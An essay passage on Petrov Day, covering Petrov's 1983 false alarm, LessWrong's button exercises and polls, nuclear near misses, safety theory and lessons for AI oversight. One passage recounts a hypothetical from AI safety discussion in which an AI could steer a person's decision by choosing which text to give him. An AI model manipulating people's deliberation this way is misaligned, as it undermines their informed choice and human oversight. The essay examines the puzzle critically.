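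Whether an error can be reversed matters more here than whether Petrov acts or refrains. If he wrongly called a real attack false, radar might reveal the mistake within minutes. If he wrongly confirmed an attack and his superiors fired, nobody could recall the missiles. Bloom's rule works best for choices like this, where only one error leaves time for correction, and gives much less guidance when both errors are permanent.

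### What an honest report would have said

Babcock treats Petrov's independence as part of his job, which makes the point stronger than it first appears. The General Staff already had the computer's output and needed the opinion of someone who knew the system.

A small calculation shows how much such a person can add. All the figures in it are inventions. Suppose the chance of an American attack in a given hour was 1 in 100,000, or about 8% a year. Suppose that only 1 attack in 100 would show just five missiles, because a real first strike would almost certainly be massive. Finally, suppose that Oko gave a false signal of five missiles once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. The odds of a real attack, once the signal appears, are then:

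(1/100,000 × 1/100) ÷ 1/10,000 = 1/1,000

A false alarm is a thousand times more likely than an attack. If every attack looked like this one, the middle figure would be 1 instead of 1/100, and the odds of an attack would be 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. A false alarm would still be more likely, because attacks are so rare. But Petrov knew from his briefings what an attack should look like, and that knowledge makes the odds of a false alarm a hundred times higher.

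Petrov's estimate, which he gave Shuster as 50-50, was much higher. To reach even odds in the example, the chance of an attack in that one hour would have to be 1%, or Oko would have to give such a false signal only once in 10 million hours, which is more than 1,100 years. Oko had been on combat duty for less than two years, so nobody could have known it was that reliable. Petrov was probably describing how uncertain he felt rather than reporting a calculation.

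His estimate nonetheless fits poorly with the honest-reporting reading. A participant in the 2023 poll claimed that Petrov believed the alarm was false and would otherwise have reported an attack. But by his own account, Petrov was evenly divided on whether it was false. According to the Sun Journal, he then reported a false alarm "in a firm voice". If both accounts are accurate, he sounded surer than that estimate suggests. He may have grown more confident during the checks, or he may have chosen his words partly for their effect.

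A strictly honest officer who thought the odds were even would have said that the system showed five missiles, that he had good reasons to doubt it, and that he could not rule out an attack. That report best fits the reading of Petrov Day that values honest reporting, but one of the 2021 critics had considered something close to it and thought it an evasion. The critic wrote that Petrov could have passed on the data with his opinion that it was wrong and left the decision to others, but that he would then have been one anonymous official among many who had some input on the way to nuclear war.

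Petrov's own account contradicts the claim in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear weapons, that he decided not to report the warning at all. The paper follows the less reliable version of the story. If that version were true, it would take the disagreement further, because Petrov could stand for independent judgement but hardly for honest reporting.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posed a related puzzle on LessWrong in 2018. Petrov has decided not to warn his superiors and asks an AI for material on computer malfunctions. The AI is meant to be corrigible, which here means helping people deliberate without steering them. It has time to offer only one of two introductory texts, and can predict that Petrov will warn his superiors if he reads the first but not if he reads the second. If it declines to answer, the interruption will make him warn them anyway.

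One reply was that the AI should choose whichever text Petrov would consider more accurate and useful, regardless of what he would do after reading it. Armstrong objected that an adviser that ignores outcomes might follow a sensible-sounding rule even when it leads to disaster. Someone else suggested that the AI should say its texts were inconclusive, which would itself be useful information.

Petrov was in the AI's position when he picked up the telephone, because he knew roughly what each answer might cause. The risk that a listener may overreact is a serious argument for shading a report, but shading works only while the listener does not expect it. If officers are known to say "false alarm" whatever they believe, their superiors will learn nothing from the words and will go back to relying on the computer. Petrov's call was valuable because he would have reported an attack if the evidence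 had persuaded him.

### What the 2023 poll found

On Petrov Day 2023, LessWrong privately messaged people who had been active on the site in the previous 24 hours to ask which of Arnold's four virtues mattered most. Bloom counted 252 responses when he began his write-up. LessWrong then told 181 of the respondents that their choice was in the minority, and that the first person from any minority group to click a link would make their virtue the focus of the next year's event. Thirty-one of them (17%) clicked.

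| Virtue | Votes | Later clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding actions that noticeably endanger civilisation | 144 (57%) | 17 of 104 |
| Resisting social pressure | 56 (22%) | 8 of 40 |
| Accurately reporting one's beliefs | 27 (11%) | 4 of 19 |
| Quickly orienting to new situations | 25 (10%) | 2 of 17 |

(The groups in the last column add up to 180, one fewer than Bloom's total.)

The staff had spent under ten minutes on the poll's options. One reader found the poll "transparently biased" because the message introduced Petrov Day in terms that matched the first answer, which was also the longest. Users could not record an abstention. One user edited the link to submit a fifth choice and received the follow-up meant for people who had chosen "resisting social pressure", which he thought roughly described what he had done. The links also misspelled Petrov's name as "Petroy".

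The poll could not have settled what Petrov Day means, even if it had been carefully designed. It asked which virtue people considered most important, and some respondents thought Petrov had mainly displayed a different one. The options also overlap. As one commenter put it, not destroying the world is the outcome people want, and the other three virtues help to achieve it. Someone could therefore vote for not destroying the world and still agree with nearly everything the button's critics had said.

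The second stage had a worse flaw. LessWrong told everyone that they were in the minority, including the people who had chosen the most popular answer. Bloom said it had been quicker not to write a separate message for the majority, and Arnold later put it down to haste. More than half of those who clicked belonged to the majority, so they were trying to overrule a collective choice they agreed with. Others in the majority may have held back out of deference to a larger group that did not exist. One reader gave the event 10 out of 10 for avoiding destructive actions, because it had no big red button, and 0 out of 10 for accurately reporting beliefs.

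People also clicked for reasons that had little to do with imposing their values. Kosoy saw that there was a race, clicked before she had understood the message, and misread it again afterwards. Two others assumed it was a game or an experiment and wanted to see what would happen. The first person to click did so within about a minute and a half, felt terrible, and tried to work double time to take their mind off it. The poll is decent evidence that people act rashly when they believe they are in a race. It is weak evidence on whether believers in one virtue are more domineering than the rest, because the honest-reporting group had only 19 people and a single click moves its rate by five percentage points.

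### The 2024 game

Bloom at first proposed dedicating the next year's event to the virtue the majority had chosen. Kosoy objected that the message had promised the event to the first person from a minority to click, who had chosen accurate reporting, and the staff eventually kept to that wording. They then called the first person to click overall to a surprise meeting and gave them an hour to design a game. This person had voted for not destroying the world, so Arnold was making them design for a virtue they had not chosen.

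More than 300 users opted in, on two sides called East Wrong and West Wrong. Each side had five generals, any of whom could launch, and one duty officer, named Stanislav Petrov on one side and Stanley Peterson on the other. If only one side attacked, each of its generals would gain 1,000 karma, the points LessWrong users earn when others vote for their posts. Generals on any side that was hit would lose 300. If nobody fired, each general would gain 100. A commenter worked out that the generals could do better by cheating their own citizens. If the sides tossed a coin for the right to attack and the loser agreed not to retaliate, each general could expect to gain 350.

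Only the duty officers could see the sensors, which always showed some incoming missiles and tended to show more during a real attack. Every hour they had ten minutes to report either "all clear" or "incoming nukes". They earned 200 karma for a correct report and lost 300 for a wrong one.

Nobody launched, and every report that counted was "all clear". This was a better test of restraint than the earlier buttons, since the generals had something to gain by firing. But it was still a mild test, because the generals knew that LessWrong would publish their names the next day, and some citizens had already threatened to downvote the posts of anyone who got them nuked.

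The quiet result also depended on an accident. An unrelated bug took LessWrong down for about an hour, and the organisers skipped the report due then. They later learned that one of the duty officers had told a moderator to report an attack if the number of missiles exceeded a threshold. Given the numbers the software could produce, this would have sent a false warning about 40% of the time. The officer explained that it was early in the game and he did not yet know whether a general could launch without his teammates finding out.

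A false warning would not necessarily have led to a launch, because the generals could talk to the other side. But they had also committed to retaliating, and nobody knows what they would have done. One reader thought LessWrong's users were too skilled for such games. Another replied that people had been similarly confident in 2020, before someone tricked a code-holder into taking down the site.

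Once the generals had staked their reputations on honesty, the same duty officer decided to report "all clear" however many missiles he saw. That was sensible, and a commenter had reached the same strategy from the rules alone. But the generals could then learn nothing about the sensors from his later messages.

The scoring encouraged this. A duty officer who thinks the probability of an attack is *p* expects 200*p* − 300(1 − *p*) karma from reporting one, and 200(1 − *p*) − 300*p* from reporting "all clear". Reporting an attack has the higher expected score only when *p* is above 50%, so an officer who is 1% sure of an attack and one who is 49% sure should both report "all clear". Arnold later suggested stakes of 50 karma for "all clear" and 300 for "incoming nukes", but the threshold would still be 50%.

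A game that rewards people for reporting what they believe has to let them say how sure they are. Suppose the officer states a probability *q* of an attack and loses points in proportion to (1 − *q*)² if there is one and *q*² if there is not. If he believes the probability is *p*, his expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so he does best by stating what he thinks. Petrov could have told his superiors by telephone that he thought the odds were even, but the players of 2024 had two buttons and no way to express doubt.

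## The case for fixing the system rather than praising the person

Some people think Petrov Day should be about the system around Petrov rather than personal qualities such as restraint, independence and honesty. If millions of lives depended on one officer's judgement, the sensible response is to build a system that doesn't rely on such an officer.

The simplest version of this view is that there should be no button. An EA Forum user wrote in 2021 that this was the most important lesson of Petrov's story, and that it was a tragedy for human welfare to depend on people like him. A commenter on Pace's 2020 announcement argued that the more buttons there are, the more likely it is that circumstances will give someone a compelling reason to press one. Another added that outsiders can hack a button or trick its holder, so although LessWrong had given 270 people direct access to its button, "the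 entire world has indirect access."

The main objection is deterrence. In the same thread, someone argued that a country known never to press its button invites its enemy to strike first. The reply was that real countries have faulty warning systems, face liars and cannot verify each other's commitments. A country that disarms alone may be less safe, but any button that remains could be pressed by mistake. The no-button view is therefore most convincing as a case for mutual reductions, or for removing buttons that deter nobody, such as LessWrong's.

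*Petrov Day is not about unilateral action*, a short forum post, calls it a failure of humanity that a few people's difficult decisions came to matter so much, and blames the unrestrained escalation that preceded them. The warning signs it lists include getting information from an ever narrower range of sources and fighting opponents in ways that make them fight back. It recommends reducing people's motivation to fight rather than their means. The post gives no historical evidence, and some of its signs are too broad to be useful. For example, it lists acting in step with large and powerful groups, which people who negotiate arms treaties also do.

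### The 2020 shutdown

In 2020, Pace emailed the launch codes at 1:26 am Pacific time. Just over three hours later, a recipient named Chris Leong entered his, and LessWrong's front page went down for 24 hours.

Leong had asked on Facebook whether he should press the button. A friend who saw the post created an account called "petrov_day_admin_account" and messaged him and several other users. The message said they were among 30 people chosen for a second stage, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes later. He had noticed that the message came from a different account, but it felt legitimate. He thought of asking the moderators but assumed they were asleep. Two of LessWrong's administrators had received the same message and would have known it was fake, but they were asleep.

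Pace had tried to choose people who would not want to take the site down, and had spent about five hours reading comments by users he did not know well. He had not considered that someone might take it down by mistake. He concluded that people with destructive powers must also be hard to trick. He regretted not checking who had submitted made-up codes in 2019, because Leong was one of them.

These are mostly lessons about choosing people better. The staff had written a feature to make the home page unavailable, and it had worked as intended, so a commenter thought the analysis should go further and ask why anyone had thought it acceptable to write such code.

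Other commenters thought the trick matched Petrov's situation more closely than the planned exercise did. Leong received an official-looking warning that something bad would happen unless he acted. He had little time, and there were clues that the warning was false. The comparison is fair, although Leong thought he was playing a game and Petrov had years of experience with the system he doubted.

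The trick also exposed a weakness in Bloom's rule that nobody should commit a destructive act on their own judgement. Leong said the message had erased the difference between acting and not acting, because doing nothing seemed to mean letting the site go down. Anyone can try to get round the rule by describing the destructive act as protective. Requiring two people's codes would have made the system more robust, since the impostor would have had to fool both.

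### The 2022 shutdowns

In 2022, LessWrong let people press the button anonymously, as critics had suggested. The karma required started at 2,300 on the evening of 25 September and fell over the next 24 hours, so more and more users could press it. The anonymity depended on a promise, because Habryka said that making the culprit truly untraceable would have taken many hours of work.

For the first hour nobody could launch, because Bloom had forgotten to publish the code that everyone needed. At 10:55 pm the front page went down. The karma threshold was then 2,100, which 290 users met, but none of them was responsible. Habryka grew suspicious and found a bug within the hour. The program was supposed to reject anyone with too little karma, but accounts with zero karma had no karma figure stored, so the check let them through, and one of those users had launched.

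The staff decided at 12:36 am to restore the page and continue. Bloom acknowledged that there would be no such second chance in real life. The next morning he took the entire site down for a while with a badly tested fix to the opt-out checkbox. At 5:33 pm, when the threshold had fallen to 200 and 1,504 users could launch, somebody took the front page down again, this time within the rules. It stayed down for the remaining two hours and 27 minutes.

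Bloom wrote the faulty check in a rush before leaving for a conference. A second person reviewed the code, but a reader who looked up the change thought the reviewer had suggested the faulty logic, which would mean the review introduced the error.

Bloom took some comfort that 335 users with more than 300 karma visited the site that day and the page stayed up until the karma threshold fell below their level. But he admitted that a high-karma user could have waited until there were more possible suspects. Another user wrote that they and a friend had been "100% going to press the button" until the first shutdown, which was caused by a software bug, spoiled the fun.

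### Dividing the blame

After the 2020 shutdown, a commenter asked why anyone would judge the person who entered a code more harshly than the people who devised the system and emailed codes to hundreds of users. In 2022, someone put numbers on this using the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The parties arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds. A party's share is its average credit over every possible order of arrival.

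Suppose a shutdown needs the organisers, who provide the button, and any one of six users willing to press it. If these seven parties arrive one at a time, the organisers' arrival makes the shutdown possible unless they come first, when there is nobody to press the button. They come first in one-seventh of the possible orders, so their share is 6/7, or about 86%. The six users split the other seventh equally, so each gets 1/42, or about 2.4%.

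With *k* willing users, the organisers' share is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is half when there is one willing user and approaches 100% as the number grows. This makes sense as a measure of how much the outcome depended on each party, because any one of many willing users is easy to replace.

The calculation makes less sense as a measure of guilt. The user who pressed the button gets the same 2.4% as each of the five others who would have pressed it, and that share shrinks with every additional person willing to do so. The calculation is more useful for prevention. If the organisers remove the button, there can be no shutdown, whereas persuading one of the six users not to press it leaves five who still might.

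### Nuclear accidents and close calls

Scholars of nuclear accidents make similar arguments with much better evidence. In the 1980s, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and are so tightly connected that a fault spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" and thought society should abandon nuclear weapons.

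In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested this theory against declassified records of the American nuclear arsenal. The test was demanding because the military had every reason to prevent accidents and plenty of money and discipline to do so.

Sagan found many close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, one that meant war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, an American radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. The operators reported a missile, and the mistake became clear only when nothing exploded. In both cases, two unrelated events combined in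 a way that designers were unlikely to have tested.

Better equipment would have prevented only some of these incidents. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Only three came from errors in warning systems: Petrov's alarm, an exercise tape that American operators mistook for an attack in 1979, and a faulty computer chip in 1980. The study lists escalating conflict as a cause in five cases, which is better evidence for the argument about escalation than anything in the forum post.

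Lewis and colleagues also warn that nuclear organisations tend to treat safety as a matter of culture and blame individuals, which stops them from learning about structural faults. Praise can have the same effect, because people who remember Petrov's courage may forget to ask why the Soviet military was using Oko at all. Yet in the same study they conclude that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by going against protocol.

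One of them may have been Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried nuclear torpedoes during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force it to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the charges in advance, but nobody had told the submarines. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently could not reach Moscow. He thought war might have started and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" Arkhipov persuaded him to wait for orders.

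The story is less certain than it sounds. Savitsky's words come from Vadim Orlov, who was on board and whose recollections appeared in a book 40 years later. Orlov also gave some of the credit to another officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Savitsky's angry outburst fell short of a launch order, and even preparing to fire could be for show. The captain of B-130, another of the submarines, readied torpedoes mainly because he feared his political officer would report him for reluctance. Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear attack, but nobody can say how close B-59's crew came to making one.

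If the story is true, it also shows the value of good design. A launch from B-59 required three senior officers to agree, whereas the other submarines required only two. By contrast, the American fighters that went looking for a lost spy plane near Alaska on 27 October carried nuclear missiles that each pilot could fire on his own by pressing a few buttons.

### Safeguards fail too

Perrow's opponents believe well-run organisations can prevent most disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their recommendations, which include independent channels for making decisions, constant training, learning from near misses, and giving authority to the people closest to the danger. That last recommendation would put someone like Petrov in the system on purpose. On this view, his judgement was one of the safeguards, and a good designer would make sure the next officer had the same knowledge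 and freedom to reject the computer's warning.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that this school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Adding independent checks, for instance, helps only if they are in fact independent. Suppose each of two checks accepts 1% of false alarms as real. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false alarm only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each check's errors come from a cause that fools both, the figure rises to about 0.11%, roughly eleven times as high. A second satellite with the same software and a similar view of the clouds might have agreed with the first.

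Extra checks also take time and can reject a real warning, as Petrov's could have. His best reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only a few missiles, but a critic on LessWrong pointed out that some attack scenarios did involve only a few, fired by surprise to kill leaders and disrupt command.

Fixes can also create new dangers. Sagan favoured modernising nuclear arsenals and working actively to stop more countries from acquiring them. Campbell Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, accepts Sagan's evidence about accidents but argues that these policies may make a major nuclear war more likely. Trying to disarm a country that has nuclear weapons, or to stop one that badly wants them, can start a conflict.

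The more robust recommendations give people time. Lewis and colleagues suggest slowing down decisions in a crisis, involving more decision-makers, and avoiding large military exercises when tensions are high. These measures help whether the original error came from a satellite, a tape or a frightened captain. A few people also prepare for the possibility that every safeguard will fail. *Celebrate Petrov day as if the button had been pressed* (2025) suggests spending the holiday finding the safest place at home to shelter, storing three litres of water per person per day, and cooking without electricity. (The author planned to take the family to a museum submarine to play at being Arkhipov.)

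### What carries over to AI

Governments have begun to address the role of AI in nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That commitment is worth having, but it covers only the final decision. A leader may make that decision after seeing only an AI system's assessment. Such a system could improve on Oko by comparing satellite data with radar and intelligence reports. But if it merged them into a single score, officers would lose the separate evidence they need to notice when the score is wrong. Human control over a nuclear warning system requires people who know it as well as Petrov knew Oko, evidence that has not passed through the AI, and enough time to weigh that evidence.

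The argument for fewer buttons applies to AI more broadly. Pace wrote in 2020 that as humanity progresses, more people become able to end the world, and the standard people must meet rises too. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, made a similar point in 2011, saying that individuals and small groups with powerful technologies would increasingly determine the future. But if the number of such people keeps growing, even very high standards will eventually fail, as the earlier calculation about launch codes shows. It is safer to limit the number of people who can build or obtain an AI system capable of irreversible harm. Judging by the 2020 shutdown, that number should include everyone who could steal the system or trick its owners, as well as the owners.

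Such limits concentrate power with whoever keeps access, and Craig's warning about enforcement applies to them too. They also require somebody to recognise the dangerous technology in advance, and experts can get this wrong. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives".

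The comparison with Petrov is weakest as a guide to what an individual should do. His cautious option was clear, and it had almost no downside if he was right. A company that delays a useful AI system gives up its benefits even if the delay was wise, and its staff may disagree about whether releasing the system or withholding it is the cautious choice. Petrov's computer also reported an enemy attack, so the safe course was to doubt it. When a test indicates that an AI system is itself dangerous, an engineer who dismisses the result as a false alarm may look like Petrov while acting recklessly.
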